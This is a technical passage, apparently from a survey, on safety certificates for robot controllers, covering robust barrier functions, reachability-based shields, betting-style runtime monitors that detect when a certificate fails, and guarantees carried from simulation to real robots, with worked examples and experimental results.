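The truck example shows that a gradual loss of safety is only useful if the enlarged set still excludes the obstacle. Kolathaya and Ames similarly restrict their definition to limited disturbances, because a large disturbance implies states "far into the unsafe zone". A designer can define the safe set more strictly than necessary, but needs an estimate of the disturbance to decide how much stricter to make it.

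The derivation also covers only disturbances that act through the input. If the car ahead brakes harder than the assumed 10 m/s², h falls faster even though the truck's brakes are working perfectly. The margin depends on how strongly the truck's own input affects h, so it was not designed to offset the other car's braking. Errors in the measured state are easier to include, because a controller that works from a slightly wrong state sends a slightly wrong input. Nanayakkara and colleagues use this relationship to extend their guarantee to measurement errors.

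Finally, the actuators must be able to deliver the extra input. In the example from Kolathaya and Ames, the improved controller commands u = −4 at x = 2. If the actuator can deliver at most 0.4 in either direction, a disturbance of 1 still leaves a net push of 0.6, and x grows without limit as before. Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that a designer can add their margin to any valid control barrier function, but only if the input has no limits.

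A shield can at least detect when no input satisfies every safety condition within the actuator limits. The one in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* continually calculates the range of inputs that do. In simulations of a two-wheeled balancing robot with a torque limit of 1.18 newton-metres, the range never became empty, but it narrowed to as little as 0.007 newton-metres.

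### Estimating the disturbance

A margin against the worst disturbance is larger than necessary if the actual disturbance is usually small or changes slowly. A disturbance observer estimates the disturbance while the robot runs. It compares the predicted change in the state with the actual change and attributes the difference to the disturbance. The certificate's margin then only has to cover the error in the estimate.

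van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the disturbance never exceeds a size D and never changes faster than a rate r. If the observer has gain λ and starts from an estimate of 0, its error after time t is at most

D e^(−λt) + (r/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

For a disturbance of up to 2 that changes by at most 1 per second, a gain of 10 reduces the largest possible error in the disturbance estimate from 2 to about 0.1 within a second. The shield uses this estimate to predict whether a backup controller could still bring the robot to a known safe region. A smaller error makes the prediction more precise, so the robot can move more freely.

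The guarantee now depends on the rate r. Suppose a gust instantly raises the disturbance from 0 to 2. The disturbance is within its size limit, but the observer's error jumps to 2 while the formula still gives 0.1. The error takes about 0.3 seconds to fall back to 0.1, and until then the shield relies on a false bound. The size limit is still necessary because the backup controller has to withstand every disturbance up to D.

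A higher gain would shorten this period, but it would also amplify errors in the measured state, which van Wijk and colleagues assume to be exact. The observer may also mistake errors in the robot's model for a disturbance. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* allows for this by assuming a second bound, on the size of the model error. Raising the gain does not change how much the model error contributes to the final estimation error. The rate limit has to come from earlier knowledge, physical limits or tests. The guarantee also doesn't cover sensor noise or errors in how the input affects the robot, and an input error of about 6 per cent was enough to destabilise Doyle's controller.

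### Safety as a game against the disturbance

Choosing h by hand often gives a smaller safe set than necessary. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead computes the largest possible safe set for a given uncertainty set by treating safety as a game between the controller and the disturbance. The controller maximizes the robot's smallest distance from failure over time, and the disturbance minimizes it. The value V of a state is that smallest distance when both play perfectly from that state. A controller can keep the robot safe against every disturbance in the set if and only if V is at least 0.

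Suppose a small helicopter is falling at 2 m/s. Full thrust would slow it by 6 m/s² in still air, and it is certified for disturbances that reduce this deceleration by at most 2 m/s². It would then need 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 metres to stop, so at that speed the safe set begins 0.5 metres above the floor. If the disturbance actually reduces the deceleration by 4 m/s², the helicopter needs 1 metre to stop. A shield that applies full thrust only at the edge of this set will then let the helicopter hit the floor at 1.4 m/s.

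Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, used this method to let quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors, learn to fly without crashing. Their model had only two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and treated everything else as an unknown vertical acceleration that depended on the state. The vehicle had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 metres. While V was above 0, a learning algorithm could give any command. At the boundary, the shield took over with the safest action.

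In the first flight, the assumed disturbance was at most 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The learning algorithm began with all its weights at zero, so the quadrotor fell. The shield applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the algorithm could make the quadrotor climb, and after 60 the quadrotor roughly followed its target altitude.

### Learning the bound and checking it

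Fisac and colleagues also learned the disturbance bound from flight data, to avoid making it unnecessarily large. They fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements and gives an uncertainty range for each estimate. They set the bound at each state to the range that should contain the disturbance with 95 per cent probability. This probability applies to each state separately, so the chance that the bound holds at every state at once can be lower.

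Computing a new safe set can take seconds or minutes, so they added a faster check. After each measurement, it updates the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bound. If the probability falls below a threshold, the shield takes over even if the vehicle is well inside the safe set.

Acting early has a theoretical justification. For any c of at least 0, the shield can also keep the vehicle within the set of states where V is above c. The bound therefore only has to be correct along one contour V = c between the vehicle and the edge of the safe set. The further inside the safe set the vehicle is when the shield takes over, the more of these contours remain.

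Checking whole contours would have given a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for all time, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points. The flights therefore used the check at the current state, which guarantees only that the probability of V not falling at that moment is at least the threshold.

In the second flight, the quadrotor recomputed its safe set after 10 seconds of data, and the new set was too large. The measured disturbances kept approaching the edge of the learned bound, and the check repeatedly kept the vehicle away from the floor. After 20 seconds of data, a better bound produced a smaller set, and the measurements no longer cast doubt on the model. The early bound had fitted the data available at the time, like the bound of 0.36 in the previous section's scalar example.

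### Unmodelled wind

For the third flight, Fisac and colleagues used a lighter quadrotor and a fixed bound of 2 m/s² on the model's error, which was ample for normal flight. About 45 seconds in, they switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upward. The quadrotor used some of its thrust to stay level and hold its position, and this disturbed its vertical motion, most strongly near the floor.

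The quadrotor hit the floor repeatedly without the check. With it, the shield soon detected the discrepancy and kept the vehicle out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight. The collisions show that the fan had invalidated the model. The fan also broke the Gaussian process's assumption that the same state always brings the same disturbance, since the air near the floor had been calm before.

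The layout of the experiment helped the shield work. The shield's response came from the same reachability calculation as the invalid certificate, and it succeeded because climbing took the quadrotor away from both the floor and the strongest wind. If the wind had been just as strong higher up, climbing would not have made the model valid again. The effect of the fan also increased gradually as the vehicle descended, so the check had time to react. It might not have had enough time if a sudden gust had hit just above the floor.

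*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) calls the response fast but overly conservative, because the quadrotor retreated to a smaller part of its old safe set and never computed a new one. The paper's own method updates the safe set during flight, though it was demonstrated in simulation.

### A learned adversary

The grid calculation works for two state variables but soon becomes impractical as more are added. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with three neural networks. One learns to control the robot, another to disturb it, and the third to estimate V. The paper proves that the exact V is itself a valid barrier function, so the shield can correct commands smoothly before the robot reaches the boundary.

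That shield will sometimes choose inputs that the learned adversary has never faced. The adversary is therefore trained further, against controllers saved from many training runs. When the robot moves, the shield looks for a command that keeps V high enough after the adversary's reply and is as close as possible to the intended one.

They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The adversary could push anywhere on the robot's torso, in any direction, with up to 50 newtons of force. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the new shield, in 38 per cent with a shield that switches to a fallback at the last moment, and in 16 per cent with no shield. Switching at the last moment, as the quadrotor's shield also did at the boundary, leaves little room for errors in the learned V.

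All 50 trials were safe, but the failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and that bound applies only to this adversary. The proof for the learned version covers only disturbance policies close to the one the adversary has learned, so a cleverer adversary might cause a fall without exceeding 50 newtons. Oh and colleagues suggest using separate verification methods to obtain explicit certificates.

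A barrier function can be invalid even if the system stays safe in every run, as another test by Oh and colleagues shows. On a simulated pendulum with limited torque, they compared their method with a barrier function that Alan and colleagues had used for a pendulum without such a limit. The limit makes the older function invalid, yet it too kept the pendulum safe in all 20 runs, even against the worst disturbances that Oh and colleagues could compute for it.

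The quadrotor's bound of 2 m/s² and the walking robot's bound of 50 newtons were fixed before the test. The quadrotor compared its bound with measurements throughout the flight. The walking robot's shield does not measure the pushes it receives, so under a push of 80 newtons it would keep choosing commands as if 50 were the maximum.

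## Detecting from live data that a certificate no longer holds

A single measured disturbance of more than 2 m/s² would refute the quadrotor's fixed bound. Probabilistic certificates are harder to check. If a model gives some probability to every disturbance, only a pattern over many measurements can contradict it. In 2026 two research groups published monitors that look for such a pattern while the system runs and limit the probability of a false alarm. Both groups work with certificates built on supermartingales, which are random processes that never rise on average.

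### Certificates that hold on average

A supermartingale certificate for safety is a function B of the state with three properties:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set.
- From every state in the safe set, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its present value.

The probability that the system ever leaves the safe set is then at most B(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. To see why, suppose that each run stops when it leaves the safe set. B does not rise on average, so its expected value stays at most B(x₀). B is at least 1 for runs that have left and at least 0 for the others, so the probability of leaving cannot exceed B(x₀).

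Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, give an example with one state variable:

x(next) = r × x(1 − x²)

At each step r comes from a uniform distribution between −1 and 2, and the safe set is the interval between −1 and 1. The function B = x² is a valid certificate. The average of r² is 1, so the expected next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², which is never above x². For a start at x = 0.4, the certificate limits the chance of ever leaving to 16 per cent. (The true chance is zero, because no step from inside the safe set can take x beyond 0.77. Bounds of this type can be very loose.)

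B often rises even though this certificate is valid. From x = 0.4, it rises in 27 per cent of steps and can jump from 0.16 to 0.45. A single rise therefore does not prove that the certificate has failed, though a single step that violates the condition is enough to refute a deterministic barrier function.

### Betting against the certificate

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, describe a monitor that bets against the certificate with imaginary money. It starts with a wealth of 1 and repeats four steps:

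1. Choose a stake λ between 0 and 1, using only past observations.
2. Observe the next state and compute a score. The score is the change in B minus the average change that the certificate allows, divided by a number large enough to keep the score from falling below −1.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ × score.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/δ, where δ is the false-alarm rate that the designer accepts.

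While the certificate holds, the expected score is never above 0, so the wealth cannot grow on average under any choice of stakes and is a supermartingale too. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To keep the false-alarm probability at or below 5 per cent, the monitor therefore raises its alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

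The proof is the same as for the certificate. If the monitor stops betting when its wealth reaches 20, its expected wealth is still at most 1. At most 5 per cent of runs can therefore reach 20, because a larger share would raise the average above 1. This argument doesn't depend on the number of steps, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent over a run of any length. An ordinary significance test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time it is used, so an engineer who repeats it on fresh data 100 times a day should expect about five false alarms a day.

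### A robot on a hill

In an example from Giacobbe and colleagues, a robot starts at a distance of 10 from its target and moves forward or slips back by 0.01 at each step. In the model, it slips with probability 1/4, so the distance should shrink by 0.005 per step on average. The certificate requires this average decrease everywhere before the target. It proves that the robot reaches its target, not that it stays in a safe set, but the monitor works the same way. The model leaves out a hill between positions 7 and 3, where the robot slips more often.

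A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step −1/4. With a stake of 0.4, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.9.

| Slip probability | Expected score | Expected growth factor per step | Wealth after 50 steps with an average number of slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (as modelled) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 3/8 | 0.125 | 1.05 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 51 |

With a slip probability of 1/2, the wealth typically exceeds 20 after about 38 steps. With the modelled probability, it typically shrinks, though rare large gains keep its expected value at 1. This is a problem because the robot needs about 600 steps to reach the hill, and by then a constant stake of 0.4 would have reduced the wealth to about 1/3000 of its starting value.

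To deal with this, Giacobbe and colleagues' monitor bases its stake on past scores and bets nothing when they show no sign of a violation. It also keeps some of its starting wealth in reserve to open new accounts at regular intervals. Moving wealth between accounts does not change the total, so the false-alarm rate stays the same.

The score also depends on how much the designer knows. A cruder score requires knowing only that the certificate cannot fall below 0 and must not rise on average. That score is positive on average only if the robot slips more than half the time. In the tests the slip probability never exceeded 1/2, so a monitor using the cruder score could have detected these hills only by luck.

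### How long detection takes

Giacobbe and colleagues prove how many observations are enough to detect a lasting violation:

N ≥ (8/ε²) × log(1/(δργ))

Here ε is the smallest expected score during the violation, ρ is the wealth of the betting account when the violation begins, and γ is the accepted probability of missing it. The proof assumes that no score exceeds 1 and that the stake is always ε/2. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by at least ε²/4 per step on average, and half of this growth is an allowance for random shortfalls.

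For ε = 0.1, δ = γ = 0.05 and ρ = 1, the formula gives about 4,800 observations. The main difficulty is detecting small violations, because halving ε raises the number to about 19,200, while reducing the false-alarm rate δ from 5 to 1 per cent raises it only to about 6,100.

The monitor chose its stake in one of three ways: weighting all remembered scores equally, favouring recent ones, or favouring those from states close to the present one. Each version had 50 simulated runs per fault. The table shows the number of runs in which each version detected the fault within 32,768 observations.

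| Fault | Share of observations in violation | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, heating 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Building, heating 12% weaker | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts in 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts in 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| LQR controller, input 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
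| LQR controller, input 20% weaker | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the building, the weaker heating broke the certificate only in some states. Averaged over the whole run, B changed by less than the certificate allowed, so a monitor that weighted all scores equally had nothing to bet on. The version that gave more weight to scores from nearby states bet only where earlier scores had been high. It needed a median of 732 observations to detect the 12 per cent loss and 3,043 to detect the 8 per cent loss.

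The LQR results show that small faults can be hard to detect even when they violate the certificate at every step. With the input 5 per cent weaker, every version missed the fault in more than half of the runs. With it 20 per cent weaker, the median delay was between 1,349 and 2,264 observations, depending on the version. The formula's estimate is much higher. At the average score in those runs, it gives about 20,000 observations for even a 50 per cent chance of detection. Neither fault threatened stability, because both losses were well within the LQR gain margin, but the certificate was stricter and required B to change exactly as the model predicted.

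### Certificates learned from data

Cao and colleagues monitor certificates that a neural network learned from samples. Such a certificate may be wrong from the start, because its training data cover only some of the states.

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when B reaches 1/δ times its starting value. While the certificate holds, B is itself a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to δ. But the alarm threshold depends heavily on the starting state. With δ at 5 per cent, a run that starts at B = 0.001 triggers an alarm at 0.02. A run that starts at 0.1 triggers one only at 2, although the system may already have left the safe set when B reaches 1.

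Their alternative sets the stake using a sum of past changes in B, with older changes counting for less. The stake grows with this sum and is zero when the sum is negative. Without the discounting, the sum would equal the present value of B minus its starting value, and an early fall could offset a later rise.

Cao and colleagues also vary the alarm threshold over a run of known length. Their patient threshold starts at about 1,090 and falls to the usual 20 by the last step, so a brief disturbance after a drone's take-off is less likely to cause an alarm. The false-alarm rate remains at most 5 per cent. Their impatient threshold starts at about 7 and rises to 20, which suits cases such as a car approaching a pedestrian crossing but raises the limit on false alarms to 13.6 per cent. They prove that a threshold fixed in advance cannot guarantee 5 per cent for every betting strategy if it drops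 below 20 at any step.

They compared both monitors on simulated systems, with 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. When the certificate was valid and the threshold was constant, the highest false-alarm rate for any starting state was 4.8 per cent with the simple monitor and 0.9 per cent with the adaptive one.

They then invalidated a certificate for an oscillator by adding noise to one of its two state variables from step 100 onwards. With the patient threshold, the simple monitor's worst-case alarm rate (the rate from the starting state with the most alarms) was 100 per cent, compared with 81.5 per cent for the adaptive monitor. But the simple monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5 per cent for only 17.9 per cent of starting states, compared with 79.9 per cent for the adaptive monitor. The simple monitor's worst-case rate thus came from a few states where B started very low. On another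 system, whose learned certificate was wrong from the beginning, the adaptive monitor did better on both measures.

The false-alarm guarantee covers one episode, because the monitor resets its wealth at the start of each. With a 5 per cent limit per episode, the monitor could raise up to 50 false alarms on average over 1,000 episodes with a valid certificate. An engineer can divide the 5 per cent among the episodes, but this raises the threshold in each and makes violations harder to detect.

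### Testing the data instead of the certificate

Many deployed models have no function B to track. For example, the guarantee for a medical risk model often assumes only that new patients resemble those in the test data. A monitor can test whether the data are exchangeable by checking if their order carries information.

In *Betting on Moments*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) describes a monitor that gives each new observation a strangeness score and ranks it among all observations so far. If the data are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, and betting on high or low ranks earns nothing on average. Ville's inequality again limits false alarms, so if the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) used such tests to decide when a model needs retraining. The simplest bets detect only changes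 in the average rank, so Hallberg Szabadváry adds bets on changes in spread and other features.

In these tests, evidence of a change can fade because the new observations join the pool used for ranking, which makes later ones look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls this test-time contamination. A fixed reference pool avoids it, but the ranks are then no longer independent, so the usual proof of a limit on false alarms fails. For this reason, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a measured false-alarm rate rather than a proven one. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) restores a proven limit with a different betting rule.

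Exchangeability is also weaker than the independence that many certificates need. In the earlier plant, x(next) = 0.8x + w, suppose w is drawn once and then held at 0.8. A constant sequence is exchangeable, so there are no grounds for an alarm from an exchangeability test on w, but the state passes the certified bound of 3 at step 7. A test of whether w averages zero would work better. If it puts half its wealth on a positive average and half on a negative one, with a stake of 0.5 each, its wealth reaches 20 at step 11, still four steps after the state passes the bound.

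The states of a controlled plant are rarely exchangeable, even when nothing is wrong, because each state depends on the one before. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) therefore tests a model's predictions of the next state without assuming exchangeability.

An exchangeability test also reacts to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive at the hospital, the data change, but the model may work as well as before because it was trained on many such patients. A much older population or a new microbe, however, could make its predictions unreliable.

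Their monitor estimates how much more common each type of patient has become and weights the ranks accordingly. It raises an alarm only if this correction fails. A second monitor tracks only the inputs and helps find the cause. If both detect a change, the patients have probably become too different for the correction to work. If only the main monitor does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

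On three datasets, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the weighted monitor detected harmful changes after an average of 116 to 190 observations. A method that tested how often the model's prediction intervals missed the true value took 537 to 803. The unweighted test was about as fast as the weighted one, so the benefit of weighting is avoiding unnecessary alarms. But the monitor needs the true outcome after each prediction.

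Such a monitor has assumptions of its own. The first four versions of the paper by Prinster and colleagues omitted the assumption that a new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. They later found a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. The correction did not affect their experiments.

Designers who can tolerate occasional false alarms can choose a weaker guarantee, which limits how often false alarms occur on average rather than the probability of ever raising one. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) distinguishes these two guarantees. When Prinster and colleagues allowed one false alarm per 20,000 observations on average, the detection delay on medical spending data fell from 116 to 102 observations.

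### Acting on an alarm

An alarm does not determine what to do next. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for these tests, deliberately leaves that decision to the user.

Cao and colleagues tested stopping a simulated robot arm and locking its brakes whenever the monitor raised an alarm. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, controlled the arm in three tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The researchers introduced six faults, which rotated the model's commands or pushed the robot's hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace.

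With the impatient threshold, the stop reduced the number of unsafe runs from 83 to 19 out of 180 faulty runs, and the number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. With the constant threshold 40 runs were unsafe, and with the patient one 65 were. In one run with reversed commands, the alarm came at step 154 under the impatient threshold, while the same run without the stop left the workspace at step 206.

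No alarm occurred in 30 runs without a fault. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because nobody had proved the certificates valid. A neural network had learned one for each task from 20 normal runs, and the false-alarm guarantee applies only if the learned function is a supermartingale. Like the grid's relays, the braking does not depend on the certificate, but it works only where stopping is safe, which rules out a flying quadrotor.

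The recorded data can also help repair the controller. Cao and colleagues used three more runs per task and fault to estimate how the fault changed the effect of each command, then used the estimate to correct the commands. After this correction, the robot completed 101 of the 180 tasks, and only one run was unsafe. Early alarms made some repairs worse by cutting the recordings short. For the bowl task with commands rotated by 137 or 180 degrees, the robot with the repaired controller succeeded in 1 of 20 runs with the impatient threshold and in 16 with the constant one.

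*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that chooses between several responses according to the resources they require. The controller estimates what type of change has occurred and requests the correct labels for a few randomly chosen recent inputs. It uses these labels to compute an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is below a limit, 20 per cent in this paper, the controller may make adjustments that require few resources. Otherwise, the model stops answering and passes its inputs to a fallback such as a human reviewer, while the controller schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version.

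The experiment used tissue images from a sequence of hospitals. The full controller allowed no violations of the limit and cost 24.6 units, where one retraining costs 12. Without the error bound, the same controller allowed 7 violations and cost 18.7 units. This is a more useful comparison than a monitor that only raised alarms, which allowed 46 violations because it never acted. Continuously adapting the model allowed 3 violations and cost 58 units.

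The error bound holds for any kind of change, provided the labelled inputs are chosen at random. But the labels in these tests arrived 50 steps late, so the bound could not include the most recent errors. A controller or robot that can fail within a few steps would need a faster signal.

### Harmless alarms and missed failures

Cao and colleagues stress that their monitor tests the certificate and does not predict harm. In the oscillator with added noise, 47 per cent of a million runs raised an alarm, but none left the safe set. The alarms stopped when they retrained the certificate without changing the system. A force of 10 newtons on the robot's hand caused alarms in 15 of 30 runs, although none of these runs would have been unsafe without the stop. The robot on the hill can also violate its certificate by approaching its target more slowly than required.

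Harm can also occur without an alarm. A valid certificate with B(x₀) = 0.16 allows up to 16 per cent of runs to fail, so failures within that limit are not evidence against it. Without the monitor, 43 per cent of runs left the safe set on the system whose learned certificate was wrong from the start. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23 per cent, so about half of the failures still happened.

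Monitors miss failures partly because they test only the states the system visits, while the certificate covers all states. The hill invalidates the robot's certificate from the first step, but the robot's data contain no evidence of this for about 600 steps. In the water tanks with the rarer inflow bursts, only 5.5 per cent of observations violated the certificate, and no version of the monitor detected them. A long run without an alarm therefore does not confirm that a certificate holds.

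The monitor is also limited by how quickly it can gather evidence. If no score exceeds 1, the wealth can at most double at each step, so reaching 20 takes at least five observations, and in practice usually far more. Some faults took the robot arm out of its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds, before the monitor had enough evidence. An attacker can exploit this delay by acting as the model predicts until one decisive move, because the earlier steps give the monitor no evidence.

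## Guarantees carried from simulation to real robots

A monitor can be too slow to prevent harm, so engineers want to know whether a controller is safe before it moves a real robot. They do much of their testing in simulation, where crashes do no damage. The simulator then serves as the disturbance model, because it determines which frictions, delays and collisions the controller encounters in testing. Roboticists call the difference between a system's simulated and real behaviour the sim-to-real gap. A certificate computed in simulation applies to the real robot only if it allows for this gap.

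### Training over a range of simulated physics

Domain randomization trains a controller in many simulated worlds at once, drawing physical properties such as friction at random from chosen ranges. Designers hope the real world will resemble one of these simulated worlds.

A well-known early case is OpenAI's 2018 robot hand, which had to turn a block to a series of requested orientations. OpenAI trained the controller entirely in simulation, randomly varying the block's size and weight, the friction, the motor strength and the sensor noise, and then ran it on a real five-fingered hand. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* reports a median of 13 successful rotations in a row on the real hand, compared with 0 for a controller trained without randomization. In simulation the median was 50, the most that a trial allowed. Randomization helped, but the simulated results were a poor guide to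 performance on the real hand.

Success over a range of simulators is evidence only about plants within that range. For the plant from the first section, x(next) = 0.8x + w, an engineer unsure of the factor 0.8 might randomize it between 0.7 and 0.9. Every simulated plant is then stable, and a million successful runs would confirm it. But the heater described in that section raises the true factor to 1.1, which makes the real plant unstable, and none of these runs would reveal that.

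A controller can meet a safety requirement on average and still be unsafe on a real robot whose physical properties fall within the simulated range. Suppose the requirement is an average of at most 5 collisions per run, and the controller has 1 collision per run in half of the simulators and 9 in the other half. It meets the requirement, but the real robot has only one set of physical properties, and if they match those of a simulator in the second half, it will have 9 collisions per run.

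### Penalising disagreement between simulators

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, train the controller to avoid situations in which the randomized simulators make different predictions. They measure safety by a cost, for example 1 for every time step in contact with an obstacle, and require the expected total to stay within a budget, with later costs counting for less. They start from an upper bound:

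real cost ≤ average simulated cost + K × average prediction error

The prediction error is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged over the situations the controller encounters in simulation. K is larger if later costs count for more, or if a small change in the state can greatly change the future cost.

Calculating the prediction error requires data from the real robot, so SPiDR estimates it from the simulators alone. At each training step, the algorithm uses several randomly drawn simulators to predict the next state from the current state and command, then adds up the variances of the state variables across these predictions. It multiplies this sum by a chosen weight and adds the result to the cost. The rest of training is unchanged, whereas methods that plan for the worst dynamics in a set (robust Markov decision processes) typically require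 much larger changes.

The team trained controllers in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, then ran them on the real robots without further training, with five trials on the car and ten on the quadruped. SPiDR stayed within the safety budget on both robots, while ordinary domain randomization exceeded it by a wide margin on both, despite having met it in simulation. SPiDR's more conservative controller also performed better on the car, because the controller trained with ordinary randomization often overshot its target. On the quadruped, an older robust method called RAMU, run with its default settings, followed its commands in 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without a fall.

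These trials are few. The theorem behind SPiDR also requires the penalty to be at least K times the true prediction error, but the penalty is based on disagreement among the simulators, which cannot detect an error they all share. If every simulator of the scalar plant omits a steady push of 1, they all predict that a state of 0 will stay at 0, while the real state moves to 1. Their disagreement is zero, so the penalty is zero whatever its weight. The method therefore works best when the real robot is close to the simulated ones, as noted by As and colleagues.

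### Assuming or fitting a bound on the gap

SPiDR's guarantee covers a training method. To certify a particular controller, an engineer can combine simulated runs with an assumed limit on how much worse the real robot can perform than the simulated one. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a method of this kind by Vincent and colleagues.

Suppose a robot's crash rate in simulation is at most 2 per cent, and the engineer assumes that the real crash rate is no more than 3 percentage points higher. The certificate then guarantees a crash rate of at most 5 per cent. If the gap is actually 8 points, the real crash rate can be as high as 10 per cent. More simulation would make the engineer surer of the 2 per cent figure but would not correct the assumed gap. Assuming a larger gap is safer but makes the guarantee looser.

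In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) bound the gap with a function γ(x, u) that varies with the state x and input u. An engineer who designs a controller from simple equations can use γ as the uncertainty set, which allows for larger errors where the equations are less accurate. To fit the function, they cover the state space with sample points, run a detailed simulator 1,000 times from each point with each input, and compare the average next state with what the equations predict. They then add margins for sampling error and for the states between the points.

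The method measures the gap between the equations and the simulator, so the certificate holds for the real robot only if the simulator is close to reality. The proof also assumes limits on how much the simulated outcomes vary and on how sharply the dynamics change between neighbouring states. In the examples, both limits are estimated from data. The guarantee covers only the average path, which may run safely between two obstacles even if half of the runs hit the one on the left and the other half hit the one on the right.

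In simulation, a small wheeled robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs when its controller used an earlier gap function, which ignored the simulator's randomness. It never collided when the controller used the new function. However, the new function allows an error of about 0.11 in the robot's position at every time step, and the robot can move at most 0.01 per step. No controller could steer around obstacles if the disturbances were really that large, so the lack of collisions shows mainly that the true gap was much smaller than the bound.

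Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, fit the gap function with a neural network, so the engineer doesn't have to choose its form in advance. They too compare equations with a simulator and rely on limits estimated from data.

### Measuring the gap with paired trials

Measuring the gap to reality takes real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some tests twice, once on the real robot and once in a simulated copy with the same object in the same position. The pairs show how far off the simulator is on average, which makes it possible to correct the results of a much larger number of simulated tests:

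estimated score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

If a controller averages 0.80 in simulation, and its real scores in the paired trials average 0.12 lower than its simulated ones, the estimate of its real average is 0.68. The method, called SureSim, also computes a confidence interval that is valid for small numbers of trials and any simulator bias.

The simulator helps only if its errors are consistent, meaning that the differences between paired real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores are equally spread out, this requires a correlation above 0.5. The team tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 pairs at a time. For one controller, the correlation was 0.72, and SureSim narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The simulator replaced about a quarter of the real trials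 otherwise needed for an interval that narrow. For a second controller, with a correlation of 0.59, it replaced about a fifth. When that controller started only from easier positions, the scores were no longer correlated and the simulator didn't help.

The proof assumes that the real and simulated tests are independent draws from the same population, which was only approximately true in this experiment. The real objects came from the team's own collection, and the additional simulated ones came from a separate library of 3D models. The team removed models unlike anything in the collection. If the remaining models were still easier to pick up than the real objects, the estimate would be too high, and the pairs would not correct it. Badithela and colleagues point out that no collection yet offers thousands of real objects with matching 3D models.

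### Simulators that only set the stakes

Chen and Weng use simulators in a way that needs neither pairs nor a bound on the gap. Their certificate is an interval for an average, such as a success rate, and they construct it with the betting tests of the previous section. The algorithm keeps a separate betting account against every possible value of the average. After each real trial, it multiplies the account against a value μ by

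1 + λ × (result − μ)

where it has fixed the stake λ before the trial. When an account reaches 20 times its starting value, the algorithm rules out that μ. The values that remain form a 95 per cent certificate.

The simulators influence only the stake, λ. Each simulator predicts a mean and a variance for the results, and the algorithm averages these predictions, giving more weight to simulators that predicted the earlier real trials well. At the boldest setting, λ = (m − μ) / (v + (m − μ)²), where m and v are the predicted mean and variance. The table shows the account when betting against μ = 0.5 for a robot whose true success rate is 90 per cent.

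| Predicted success rate | Stake λ | Effect of a success | Effect of a failure | Typical number of trials to rule out 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.6 | × 1.8 | × 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | × 1.2 | × 0.8 | 21 |
| 0.1 | −1.6 | × 0.2 | × 1.8 | never |

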